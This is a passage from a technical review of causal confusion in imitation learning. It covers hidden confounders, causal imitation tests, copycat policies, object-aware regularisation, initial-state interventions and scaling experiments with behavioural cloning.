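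The odds determine where the switch happens. An expert who errs 10% of the time, with the errors spread evenly over four wrong arms, pulls the right arm 36 times as often as any particular wrong one. The offline learner therefore multiplies its odds on an arm by 36 each time it pulls that arm. A negative report outweighs this only if fewer than one report in 37 (about 2.7%) is false. With an expert who errs 40% of the time, the factor is only 6, and up to one report in seven may be false. An expert who errs more often is thus easier to imitate offline, as Swamy and colleagues also observed in their simulations.

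They also prove bounds on how far a learner falls short of the expert on average over a very long episode. For learners that can query the expert, the shortfall is at most the error that remains in the long run, multiplied by the performance lost in recovering from a mistake, so early mistakes don't affect the bound. For offline learners, the bound adds up the errors from the whole episode, including the early ones that a learner without the hidden fact can't avoid. Swamy and colleagues prove that in some tasks the shortfall is about that large, even though the offline learner's error on the expert's histories falls to zero.

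A learner can interact without an expert by acting in the environment and adjusting its policy until its behaviour matches the recordings. The guarantee for interactive learners assumes that the history eventually reveals the hidden fact and that the learner can recover from early mistakes. The negative result for offline learners is also limited. It shows that they fail on some tasks, but they did well in a range of settings in the slot-machine test.

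In two simulated running tasks, only the expert knew the target speed at the start. When behavioural cloning received the previous five steps as well as the current one, its average score fell, while DAgger's did not fall sharply. The extra steps contained the learner's own earlier actions, which an offline learner misinterprets.

### Three regimes for more data

A learner may be unable to reproduce the expert's policy because, for example, it is missing information or its model is too small. In either case, some error rate ε remains however many demonstrations the learner sees. Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems by whether this minimum error exists and by whether the demonstrations cover the situations the learner will get into.

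In the easy regime, the learner's error can get arbitrarily close to zero, so the best approach is to collect as much data as possible and use a flexible model.

In the hard regime, the learner's error cannot fall below some minimum above zero, and the learner can reach states that the demonstrator never visits. Its total error over T steps can then grow in proportion to T²ε, where ε is its average error per step in the demonstrator's states. More recordings of the same kind neither lower that minimum nor show the learner how to recover, so it needs the expert's answers in the states it reaches.

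Spencer and colleagues call the case between these the Goldilocks regime. The learner's error has a floor, but the demonstrator visits every state the learner will visit, at least occasionally. If C is the largest factor by which the learner visits any state more often than the demonstrator does, and u is the greatest cost of a single mistake, then cloning costs at most TCuε more than the expert, or T²ε if that is smaller. With T = 100 steps, an error rate ε of 1%, C = 10 and u = 1, the bound is 10 mistakes, compared with 100 in the hard regime.

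With a simulator, the learner can reduce the 10 to about one without asking the expert any more questions. It runs its policy in the simulator to find out which states it tends to reach, then gives more weight to the demonstrations from those states. The simulator runs add information about where the learner goes, which more recordings of the demonstrator would not provide.

Spencer and colleagues speculate that many real problems belong to the Goldilocks regime. They are more definite that the standard simulated benchmarks for imitation learning are easy, and that plain behavioural cloning does very well on them once the model is flexible enough. Good scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on harder problems.

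Scaling can move a problem into the easy regime if the floor came from a model that was too small, but not if it came from a hidden confounder. Much of Kirk and Krueger's conclusion therefore depends on how often the floor comes from a hidden confounder.

### When hidden information does no harm

Imitation is sometimes possible even when the demonstrator knows more than the learner. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an exact test of when it is possible for a single decision. Their example uses drone recordings of motorway traffic. A driver reacts to the position and speed of the car in front and to its tail light, which the drone cannot see. In a simplified version, all the variables are binary, and the right action depends on whether the light agrees with the traffic situation. The driver always chooses the right action.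 The light is on half the time whatever the situation, so a learner that sees only the traffic finds that drivers choose each action half the time. A learner that copies those frequencies perfectly is right only 50% of the time.

The missing tail light harms imitation because it affects both what the driver does and whether that action is a good one. If it affected only the driver's action, a learner that copied the frequencies of the driver's actions would do as well as the driver. The formal test is whether, after the arrows leaving the action X are deleted from the causal graph, X and the outcome Y are independent given some set Z of variables that the learner can observe. This means that once Z is known, the demonstrator's choice gives no further information about the outcome except through its own effects.

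Zhang and colleagues prove that if such a set exists, a learner that copies P(X | Z) performs as well as the demonstrator. If none exists, no method can guarantee this for every system with that graph. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the test to a series of actions and proves that the extended test is also exact.

The right set Z can be smaller than the set of everything the learner observes. In another motorway experiment, the recordings also show whether a car in the left-hand lane is braking. That car responds to the same tail light as the demonstrator and also to the weather, which affects the outcome. The speed of the car in front passes the test on its own but fails it together with the left-hand car. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between the imitator's and the expert's distributions of outcomes, where 0 is a perfect match.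 It was 0.0018 with the speed alone and 0.2937 with both inputs. Extra information made the policy worse, as it did with the brake light, but here the error would remain even with unlimited data.

Even when a problem fails the test, the actual probabilities may allow imitation. In one invented system, a hidden variable affects both action and outcome, and the demonstrator succeeds 82% of the time. Copying the demonstrator's frequencies would succeed only about 70% of the time. But the action affects the outcome only through an intermediate variable that the recordings include, so the effect of each action can be calculated. By that calculation, always choosing one particular action would also succeed 82% of the time.

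Other offline methods rely on different assumptions. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes what only the expert knows from disturbances that nobody sees at the time. In its example, an airline's staff set profit margins using their knowledge of seasons and events, but fluctuating operating costs also affect ticket prices. A model that imitates the prices would partly imitate those cost fluctuations.

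Shao and colleagues assume that the disturbance is added to the expert's action and that disturbances at least k steps apart are independent. The history up to k steps ago then helps to predict the present situation but contains no information about the present disturbance. Economists call such a variable an instrument, and the method uses it to separate the expert's policy from the disturbance. The longer disturbances last, the older this history must be and the less it helps to predict the present. Even when the method works, it recovers only the best guess at the expert's action from the history, so it can't recover knowledge that left no trace in that history.

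Each of these methods relies on something the recordings do not contain, such as a causal graph or an assumption about noise, which its designers have to supply.

### Causal imitation on long tasks

The exact test is impractical for long tasks because the set of variables to consider grows with every step. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, solve the problem for a short stretch of the task and reuse the solution for the rest. They prove that this windowed adjustment gives a valid choice of inputs if no influence, hidden or visible, reaches back more than k steps and the causal structure is the same at every step. In one of their mazes, windows of one to ten steps worked best, and most methods did much worse with no history or with 100 steps of it.

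In their simulated tasks, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid robot has to find its way through a maze in at most 1,000 or 2,000 steps. A wind that the learner cannot observe pushes the ant and disturbs its compass. The expert sees the ant's true orientation, but the learner sees only the compass. For the humanoid, hidden earth tremors disturb a vibration sensor. The pattern of wind or tremors changes between training and testing, so what the learner learned about the sensor no longer holds.

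Tagor and colleagues trained imitators with four methods, producing two versions with each. The causal version ignores the disturbed sensor, as the graph requires, and the ordinary version uses every input. The methods were behavioural cloning; GAIL, which trains a policy until a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's; and SQIL and IQ-Learn, which estimate the long-run value of actions from the demonstrations and the learner's own attempts. The table gives success rates in the changed conditions, with the causal version first in each pair.

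| Task | Expert | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | SQIL | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6% | 77.9% / 0% | 74.1% / 0% | 90.7% / 0% | 84.3% / 0% |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9% | 39.8% / 0% | 7.3% / 0% | 45.0% / 0% | 58.9% / 0% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 10.4% / 5.4% | 0% / 0% | 24.7% / 0.1% | 19.1% / 2.4% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 8.0% / 5.0% | 0% / 0% | 8.0% / 0% | 3.0% / 0% |

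Tagor and colleagues report that causal SQIL and IQ-Learn averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate across the tasks, while the ordinary versions of all four methods averaged under 6%. The large humanoid maze adds little evidence, because even the expert rarely succeeds there and the uncertainties are almost as big as the differences.

Of the four methods tested in the ant mazes, behavioural cloning is the most relevant to Kirk and Krueger's argument, because it is the only one that trains entirely offline. In the medium maze, with the same demonstrations, it reached the goal in 78% of attempts without the compass input and in none with it. Offline training was therefore enough to produce a fairly robust policy once someone had removed the misleading input. On longer tasks, the causal version of cloning fell well behind the expert because small errors accumulated, which choosing the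 right inputs does not prevent.

The other three methods practise in the environment while they train, yet their ordinary versions failed almost completely. Practice exposes a misleading cue only if it includes conditions in which the cue misleads. These methods practised under the same wind as the demonstrations, when the compass was still a useful guide. Both versions earned similar returns during training, so the fault did not show.

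These results show how much causal knowledge helps, but the learners did not discover any of it themselves. Tagor and colleagues built the environments, so they had the correct graph, which helped mainly by showing which sensor to leave out. A designer who works with camera images or web text has no list of separate, named variables. The ant's hidden orientation also violates the formal condition for imitation, so the theorem does not guarantee the high success rates in the ant mazes.

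### Robust agents and causal models

An agent that adapts well to enough different changes must have causal knowledge, however it was trained. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove this in *Robust agents learn causal world models* by recovering a causal model from the agent's choices alone.

The two doors also illustrate the idea of the proof. Suppose an agent has to choose a door without seeing the prize, and it picks A. We then tell it that, with probability p, someone has moved the prize to B, and raise p until the agent switches to B. An optimal agent switches when the two doors are equally likely to hold the prize. If that happens at p = 37.5%, its choices fit an original probability of 80% for door A, because 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5. Richens and Everitt show that the agent's answers to enough such questions about changes to every variable reveal the causal graph and all its probabilities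 for everything that influences the agent's score, including variables the agent never observes.

The theorem asks a great deal of the agent:

- It must do well after every local intervention on the environment, meaning one that changes a variable without reference to the others, and after every random mixture of such interventions. It may know which change has taken place, but it cannot retrain.
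- Its decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its score. Classification and prediction satisfy this, while driving does not. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, but they have not proved it.
- The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, and the theorem sets aside a negligible set of finely balanced environments.

If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible score, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also show the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find good policies after any such change. De Haan and colleagues had earlier proved that answering interventional queries correctly requires the right graph.

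Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To make good decisions there without experimenting on patients, the doctor has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. A medical AI system would need the same knowledge to do this.

A follow-up covers agents that act over many steps. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals. Its probability of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They show that its policy determines the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

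√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n = 51 and about 0.05 when n = 201. The method offers a choice between two goals and uses the agent's first move to infer which is easier to achieve. The proof does not cover agents that aim only at the immediate outcome of their next action, because they can act optimally without revealing anything about these probabilities. It also assumes that the agent observes the whole state of the environment, which excludes the hidden confounders central to the 2022 argument.

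Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a new environment takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose two features always change together. An agent can plan well in its usual environment without knowing which feature causes the other, but it needs to know once someone changes one of them directly. A system that handles many kinds of requests may therefore have gaps in its causal knowledge that appear only when conditions change.

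These theorems show that a robust agent must have learned causal knowledge, however it was trained. They do not show that offline training fails to teach this knowledge, which Kirk and Krueger's argument also needs. Whether offline training teaches it depends on the data. Richens and Everitt note that when the training data do not determine the causal model, an agent cannot learn it and so cannot be robust in their sense. For instance, unlimited labelled examples from one environment generally do not show whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. Unlabelled examples from environments in which someone has changed the label's distribution can in principle settle the question, and a fixed dataset can include such examples.

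A fixed dataset can also include the results of other people's experiments, and a model may even learn from these records how to experiment. The demonstrations in the two-door example are uninformative about the effects of actions because the demonstrator's choices depended on a hidden fact. Random choices avoid this problem. Richens and colleagues tested their method in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents trained on trajectories from a random policy rather than on the results of their own actions. Agents trained on longer trajectories managed longer sequences of goals, and the world model recovered from their choices was more accurate, although every agent still failed completely at some goals.

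## Experiments with a planted or known misleading cue

When a cloned policy fails, its inputs usually contain so many correlated features that it is hard to tell which one caused the failure. Some researchers therefore add a misleading cue, or choose tasks where they already know the cue, and compare policies that can use it with policies that can't. In nearly all these experiments the cue is the demonstrator's previous action. The model also observes most of what the right action depends on, so the experiments test a form of causal confusion that more data could in principle fix, rather than the hidden confounders central to Kirk and Krueger's argument.

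### Adding the previous action to the input

De Haan and colleagues used five simulated tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and in Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forwards. The other three are the Atari video games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrations came from policies already trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning.

Each task had two versions. In the confounded version, the input included the previous action, as an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper and as a small symbol on the screen in the games. In the original version, random noise replaced the extra number and the game images had no symbol. The demonstrations and network architecture were the same in both versions, so a consistent difference in reward has to come from including the previous action.

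All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. Policies trained on the original inputs approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. Those also given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never did as well with the amounts tested. In Pong, the policy given the previous action had lower held-out loss but also lower reward, so choosing between the two policies by held-out loss would have selected the worse one.

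### Searching over causal graphs

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to find out which inputs the expert responds to. Each input either causes the expert's action or does not, so n inputs give 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. The confounded MountainCar has three inputs and therefore eight graphs, while Hopper has 14 inputs and 16,384 graphs.

Training a separate policy for every graph would soon become impractical, so they train one network to cover them all. For each training example they draw a random string G of n zeros and ones, and multiply each input by its digit, which blanks out the inputs marked 0. The network also receives G itself, and can therefore distinguish a blanked input from one that happens to be zero. Training minimises

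E_G[ ℓ( f([X ⊙ G, G]), A ) ],

where X is the input, A is the expert's action and ⊙ means multiplying element by element. After training, each choice of G gives the policy for one graph. In MountainCar, for instance, one of the eight uses the car's position and speed and ignores the previous action.

So far everything is offline, but choosing among the graphs requires new information, which the learner can get in two ways:

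- **Trial episodes.** The learner draws a graph, acts for a whole episode with the matching policy and records the total reward. A linear regression on the episodes so far estimates how much each input adds to the reward, and later draws favour graphs that contain the helpful inputs. The regression assumes that these contributions simply add up, so it has to estimate only about n weights and not a score for each of the 2ⁿ graphs.
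- **Expert queries.** The learner acts with a mixture of all the policies and picks out the situations in which they disagree most. The expert gives the right action for those situations only, and the learner then looks for the graph whose policy best matches the answers. For the car with the brake light, a useful query would show a pedestrian ahead and the light off.

The search found the correct inputs in MountainCar and Hopper after tens of trial episodes, and the policies performed almost as well as those trained without the cue. Dropout, which blanks out inputs at random during training but does not select among them, helped much less. GAIL did as well as the search in Hopper but took about 1,500 episodes of practice. The cue made no significant difference to GAIL in Hopper, unlike the disturbed compass in Tagor and colleagues' mazes.

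Expert queries also identified the correct inputs in MountainCar and Hopper, and gave higher rewards than DAgger for the same number of queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards. But expert queries did not help in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for the reward.

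Images are a further difficulty because individual pixels are not useful candidates for causes. For the games, de Haan and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and then reconstructs it, to represent the image as 30 or 50 numbers, each ideally describing one aspect of the scene. This compression lowered rewards somewhat even without the cue. After trial episodes, the confounded policies matched policies trained on compressed images without the cue in Pong and UpNDown, and improved considerably in Enduro. When they resampled the numbers that the search had rejected in Pong, the printed digit changed but the ball and paddles stayed in place, so the search had mostly found the right features.

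The method depends on the misleading cue being separate from the other inputs. In a further MountainCar test, de Haan and colleagues mixed the three inputs with a fixed rotation, which loses no information but means that blanking out one number no longer removes the cue. The final reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

### Why the recordings were not enough, and what the theorem adds

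Standard methods for discovering causes from recorded data failed even in MountainCar. These methods test whether an input still helps predict the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. But the previous state and action completely determine the current inputs there, so no input can add anything. De Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input carried about the action. The two true causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits, and the nuisance cue carried 0.65. Given the previous state and action, the figures were 0.013 and 0.019 for the true causes and 0.027, the highest of the three, for the nuisance cue. The test would therefore have rejected all three inputs.

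Such methods assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent in the data only where the causal graph implies it. Deterministic changes from one state to the next are common and break this assumption. For example, a goal that stays constant throughout a task can always be predicted from the past, even though it causes everything the expert does.

De Haan and colleagues also use faithfulness in the theorem that motivates their search. They consider graphs in which the previous state and action influence the current inputs, and some unknown subset of those inputs causes the expert's action. Suppose a learner's model gives the same probabilities as the expert's for every action under every intervention on the inputs:

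p_learner(A | do(X)) = p_expert(A | do(X)) for all X and A.

If both models are faithful, the learner's graph must match the expert's. When someone sets the inputs from outside, the past no longer links them to the action, so an input is related to the action only if an arrow runs from that input to the action. Two models that agree about every such relation must therefore have the same arrows. The proof needs faithfulness only after the intervention, so the deterministic transitions in MountainCar do not invalidate it.

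The theorem applies only to a learner that is right about every possible setting of the inputs, but a policy can do well in practice if it is right about the situations it reaches. The theorem also assumes that the inputs are already separated into variables, and it doesn't cover how much data or interaction a learner needs to find the graph.

### Copycat policies

A policy can often infer the previous action even when it isn't included in the input. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, argue that this explains many reported cases of causal confusion. A single camera frame does not show how fast other cars are moving, so designers often give a policy several recent frames, which also reveal what the driver has just done. Demonstrators change their actions only occasionally, so repeating the last action is nearly always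 the right prediction, just as following the brake light was. But a car that keeps repeating its last action after stopping at a red light will stay stopped when the light turns green.

Their experiments used six simulated robots: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Humanoid, Reacher and Walker2d. The experts had full information, while the learners received only joint positions, without velocities or external forces. Policies given two frames could estimate the missing velocities and also recover the previous action.

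Wen and colleagues tested whether these policies were copying earlier actions by training a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. In Hopper, for example, the prediction error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. Some cloned HalfCheetah robots never started moving, and a Walker2d robot fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same action.

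Wen and colleagues address this by training the policy against an adversary. An encoder turns the recent frames into a set of features e, from which a decoder predicts the expert's action aₜ. The adversary, a third network, is trained to predict the previous action aₜ₋₁ from the same features, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction difficult. Successive actions have so much in common that if the encoder removed all information about the previous action, the features would no longer predict the current one. Wen and colleagues therefore give the adversary the current action as well. The encoder can then keep what the two actions share without being penalized, and needs to remove only the information specific to the previous action. A second penalty, called an information bottleneck, applies to all the information the encoder passes on.

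In Hopper, the adversarial part of the method worked as designed, producing features that did not help recover the previous action once the current one was known. The error in recovering the previous action was 0.0050 from the current action alone, 0.0004 with an ordinary clone's features added, and 0.0060 with the adversarially trained features added instead. The table gives average rewards for the full method and several alternatives.

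| Task | Cloning, one frame | Cloning, two frames | Two frames with adversary and bottleneck | DAgger, 1,000 queries | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 812 (500,000 queries) | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −15 | −10 |
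| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |

The adversarial method is entirely offline and beats ordinary cloning in every task. It closes 83% of the gap between two-frame cloning and the expert in HalfCheetah but only 2% in Humanoid, so something other than copying must cause most of the shortfall in Humanoid.

The second frame improved the reward in five of the six tasks, and the difference in the sixth, Humanoid, was well within the margin of error. These results therefore do not show the usual sign of causal confusion, in which extra information makes a policy worse. The held-out loss is better evidence of causal confusion, because in all six tasks the adversarial method predicted the expert's actions less accurately than ordinary two-frame cloning but earned more reward. In Walker2d, its held-out error was 0.023, compared with 0.014 for ordinary cloning, yet its reward was more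 than twice as high.

Removing the previous action may not explain the whole gain. The bottleneck without an adversary scored 2,030 in Ant and 1,260 in HalfCheetah, achieving most or all of the improvement in those tasks. A penalty that doesn't specifically target previous actions can therefore account for much of the benefit, perhaps because it also discourages copying.

Wen and colleagues' adversarial method did better than De Haan and colleagues' graph search in the four tasks where they could run the search, even though the search used 100 episodes of interaction. They think the search failed to separate the inputs into independent factors. Their method brought no significant improvement when the inputs were images, which they left as an open problem. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) introduces a test of driving software built around copying and lists later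 offline remedies. One of these, Past Action Leakage Regularization, aims to stop a policy from overfitting to information about past actions that leaks through its inputs.

### Hiding whole objects

Park, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, introduced OREO, a method for images. They noticed that a policy cloned from ordinary Pong recordings used the score at the top of the screen to choose its moves. This policy played badly whether or not the score was visible. A policy trained with the score masked out played better, even when the score was visible again.

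OREO discourages a policy from relying on any one object. An autoencoder first assigns each region of the image one of 512 codes, and regions that look alike, such as the two paddles in Pong, tend to get the same or similar codes. During training, OREO hides each code with a probability of one half, which removes all the regions with that code together. Ordinary dropout hides scattered units, which may leave enough of a printed digit visible for the policy to use it.

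The main test covered 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen. The results below are averages over the games, scaled so that random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%.

| Method, without interaction | Previous action on screen | Ordinary screen |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 73.2% | 82.0% |
| Dropout | 79.0% | 91.5% |
| DropBlock (hides square patches of features) | 91.7% | 99.0% |
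| De Haan and colleagues' method | 71.7% | 85.4% |
| OREO | 105.6% | 114.9% |

With the cue, OREO had the best score in 15 of the 27 games. A few games account for much of its advantage in the average score, since the median rose only from 44.1% to 51.2%. On the ordinary screen, OREO scored 0 points in DemonAttack, where plain cloning scored 239.

The right-hand column makes the results harder to interpret, because OREO improved on ordinary cloning by 32.4 percentage points with the planted cue and by 32.9 points without it. Hardly any of its benefit therefore depends on that cue. Park, Seo and colleagues conclude that the method also corrects causal confusion that occurs naturally in the games. The score display in Pong supports this, but hiding objects might also help as a form of regularisation, which often improves results with small datasets.

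The planted cue did less damage than in de Haan and colleagues' experiments. It lowered the score of ordinary cloning in 18 games but raised it in eight, including Enduro and UpNDown, two of the games de Haan and colleagues had used. One possible reason is that Park, Seo and colleagues gave their policies a single frame, while de Haan and colleagues gave theirs two. A single frame does not show movement, so the previous action may have supplied useful information as well as a misleading shortcut. Park, Seo and colleagues also tried four frames on eight of the games, and the extra information lowered ordinary cloning's score from 70.8% to 62.3%.

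They also repeated the graph search with 100 episodes of interaction on six games. The search improved slightly but mostly stayed below OREO. No code was available for the image version, so they rebuilt it and found that the autoencoder's features were useless for predicting actions until they added action prediction to its training. The result casts doubt on how well the graph search works beyond the original three games, though a different implementation might have done better.

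In the driving simulator CARLA, with 150 demonstrations and no planted cue, OREO raised the success rate from 75% to 87% on straight routes and from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn. On full navigation with moving obstacles, it raised the rate from 18% to 30%. Dropout reached 26% on this task, and given the large margins of error, the difference from OREO may be due to chance. OREO also does not identify which objects are causes, so it weakens a policy's reliance on a misleading object without removing it.

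### Varying the starting state

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) identify the misleading features and remove them completely, without asking the expert for more input or using a reward. They rely on the fact that whoever collects demonstrations can usually choose how each one starts.

Later in a demonstration, almost all the variables are correlated with each other because they share a past. They share much less of a past at the first step, and randomizing the starting state removes its remaining connection with the other inputs. The method then keeps an input feature only if some part of the starting state is statistically related both to that feature and to an action the expert takes soon afterwards. It masks every other feature for the whole task.

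One of their two tasks is CartPole, in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright. They added a square to the corner of the image, and its colour, from red to green, shows the expert's previous push. The starting angle of the pole affects both how the pole looks and how the expert pushes, so the method keeps the features that show the pole. The colour of the square at the start is unrelated to the cart or the pole, so the method masks it.

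Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, given unlimited demonstrations, the method will almost surely not mask a feature that the expert really uses. They make four assumptions:

- The causal structure is the same at every time step.
- The expert responds only to features that reflect the underlying state.
- The expert reacts to a feature within a fixed number of steps.
- The probabilities vary smoothly, which is a technical condition.

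They also prove that when the start is randomised, the method still masks every misleading feature it would otherwise have masked, and in some systems it masks more. But there is no general guarantee that it will mask them all.

In CartPole, the masked policy performed nearly as well as one trained after a person had covered up the square. The same was largely true in Reacher, a two-jointed arm with a moving dot that showed the previous action, but a gap remained. Pfrommer and colleagues attribute this gap to an autoencoder that did not fully separate the dot from the rest of the image. Ordinary cloning did much worse in both tasks.

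The design suited the method because the first step has no previous action, so the experimenters could choose the square's colour and the dot's position at random. This guaranteed that both were unrelated to the starting state. The copying that Wen and colleagues studied would be harder to remove this way, because the previous action was implicit in two frames of joint positions, which a policy needs. The method also cannot help with existing recordings, such as web text, unless someone randomised their starting conditions.

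### From planted cues to larger systems

A planted cue makes a failure easy to attribute, because the experimenter can remove the cue and change nothing else. It also makes the remedy look easier than it may be in practice, since removing a printed digit leaves no close substitute for the model to use. The experiments were also small. Wen and colleagues used 1,000 to 200,000 recorded steps per task, and the Atari datasets for OREO contained about 24,000 to 170,000. Pfrommer and colleagues had up to 2,000 demonstrations of 200 steps each, or 400,000 steps, and used ResNet-18, a small image network by current standards.

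The copycat failure has since appeared with much more data. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) cloned a policy for a simulated drone from about 5.5 million frames. On held-out frames, the median error in its first velocity command was only 0.02 metres per second, but the policy completed none of 60 missions through simulated forests. Lee then swapped parts of the input between frames. Swapping the previous command changed the policy's output by a median of 0.85 metres per second, while swapping the camera image or the goal changed it by only 0.01.

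The last command was an ordinary part of the drone's input rather than a planted cue. Withholding it did not solve the problem, because the policy then relied on the measured velocity, which carries much the same information. Lee's results come from one training run per method, but the swap test identifies the cue about as clearly as planting one would.

Including history in a policy's input can hurt performance even with practically unlimited data. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained policies for simulated robot arms on a continuous stream of new demonstrations, so the policies could not overfit to a fixed dataset. Adding the previous 24 states to the input lowered the prediction error but could still make the robot perform worse. Park and Levine leave open whether the policies were copying their previous actions or whether the larger input gave them more ways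 to end up in unfamiliar situations. A swap test like Lee's could help distinguish the two. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) used more than 8,300 hours of human video game play and reached a more favourable conclusion about scale.

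## Experiments that vary the amount of data and the size of the policy

Most of the experiments with planted cues used small policies and little data, so they can't show whether causal confusion fades as both grow. Two studies from 2026 address this and seem to disagree. Yue and colleagues trained game-playing policies with up to 1.2 billion parameters and found that larger policies trained on more data relied more on what was on the screen. They suggest that scaling may be a practical solution to causal confusion. Park and Levine gave simulated robots an unlimited supply of demonstrations, but several puzzling failures remained.

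### Gameplay recordings at five scales

Yue and colleagues collected 8,300 hours of recordings from experienced players of more than 40 games, including Quake, Doom and Minecraft. At 20 frames a second, the recordings contain over 650 million image-action pairs. Their policy, Pixels2Play, predicts the next action from the last ten seconds of images and the keyboard and mouse actions that accompanied them.

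A policy that receives its own past actions as input can easily copy them. Yue and colleagues kept these inputs because the resulting policies behaved more like people, for example by holding a key down over several frames. Copying was pronounced when they had little data or when they left out the small separate network that turns the main model's output into key presses and mouse movements.

For the scaling experiments they used about 500 million frames, or 7,000 hours. They trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters on roughly 6%, 12%, 25%, 50% and 100% of these frames, and continued each run until the model overfitted or stopped improving. For the largest model, the held-out loss followed the curve

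L(D) = 1.111 + (17 / D)^0.2336,

where D is the number of training frames. The loss here is the perplexity of the keyboard predictions, which would be 1 if the model predicted every key press with certainty.

According to this curve, doubling the data removes about 15% of the loss above 1.111, the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited data of this kind. Halving the excess takes about 19 times as much data. The remaining loss is above 1, as Kirk and Krueger assume, but the curve can't show how much of it comes from hidden causes and how much from ordinary variation in when people press keys.

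The dataset was also not purely offline, because a little under 1% of it came from sessions in which a trained policy played and a person took over when it got stuck. These corrections show how to recover from a policy's own mistakes, which ordinary recordings rarely show.

### The brake light as a toy problem

Before turning to the large models, Yue and colleagues built a small version of the brake-light problem. The input says whether there is an obstacle ahead and whether the brake was on in the previous step, and it also includes three random numbers. The demonstrator brakes exactly when there is an obstacle. Since obstacles last for several steps, the brake light usually agrees with the right action. The measure of success is

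c = log P(brake | obstacle, light off) − log P(brake | no obstacle, light on).

A policy that follows only the light has a negative c. The value grows without limit as a policy approaches the demonstrator's rule.

Every network with nonlinear layers came close to the right rule, and deeper networks learned it faster. A linear network made no progress, even though a linear rule can solve the task. The length or settings of the training probably explain this better than a limit on what linear models can learn. If the loss was the usual logarithmic one, the linear network's training problem has no local minima to get stuck in, and gradient descent should eventually favour the obstacle.

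The task suits scaling because the obstacle is always visible and predicts the action perfectly. Suppose again that the driver is braking in 10% of frames and that a braking driver keeps braking in the next frame 90% of the time. The best predictor that uses only the light has an average loss of about 0.13 bits per frame, while one that uses the obstacle can get arbitrarily close to zero. ERM therefore favours the true cause, and a network only needs enough data and training to find it.

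A small change to the example reverses this. Suppose the obstacle detector is right in only 95% of frames, with errors that are independent of everything else. When the detector reports an obstacle and the light is off, the driver is braking in 18% of cases, because drivers rarely start to brake. When the detector reports no obstacle and the light is on, the driver is braking in 32% of cases. The best possible predictor now has a negative c, of about −0.6, and a car that always took the more likely action would never start to brake. More recordings would only make the estimates of these percentages more precise.

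In this example, the detector has to be right in about 98.9% of frames before braking becomes the more likely action when an obstacle first appears. If the obstacle is in the image and better vision can find it, a larger model might reach that accuracy, and driving could improve suddenly with scale. Scaling could not produce this improvement if the camera never recorded the obstacle. The toy task has no hidden confounder of that kind, so it does not test the main case in Kirk and Krueger's argument.

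### Measuring reliance on the screen

Nobody can list the true causes of a player's actions in a commercial game, so Yue and colleagues used a less direct measure for the large models. They took recorded sequences and randomly replaced some of the images with images from other scenes in the same game, leaving the past actions unchanged. Their causality score adds up the resulting changes in the model's predictions:

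score = Σ KL( f(o, a), f(õ, a) ).

Here o is the original sequence of images, õ is the altered one, a is the sequence of past actions, and f gives the model's probabilities for the next action. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A model that only repeated its last action would score zero.

The score generally rose with model size and the amount of data, but on the smallest dataset, of 30 million frames, larger models did not reliably score higher. Yue and colleagues made these comparisons at the point in training where each model's held-out loss was lowest. When they followed single models through training, the score kept rising after the models began to overfit. At some points, a 600-million-parameter model trained on 30 million frames scored higher than the same model trained on 500 million. Yue and colleagues conclude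 that greater reliance on images does not always accompany better generalisation.

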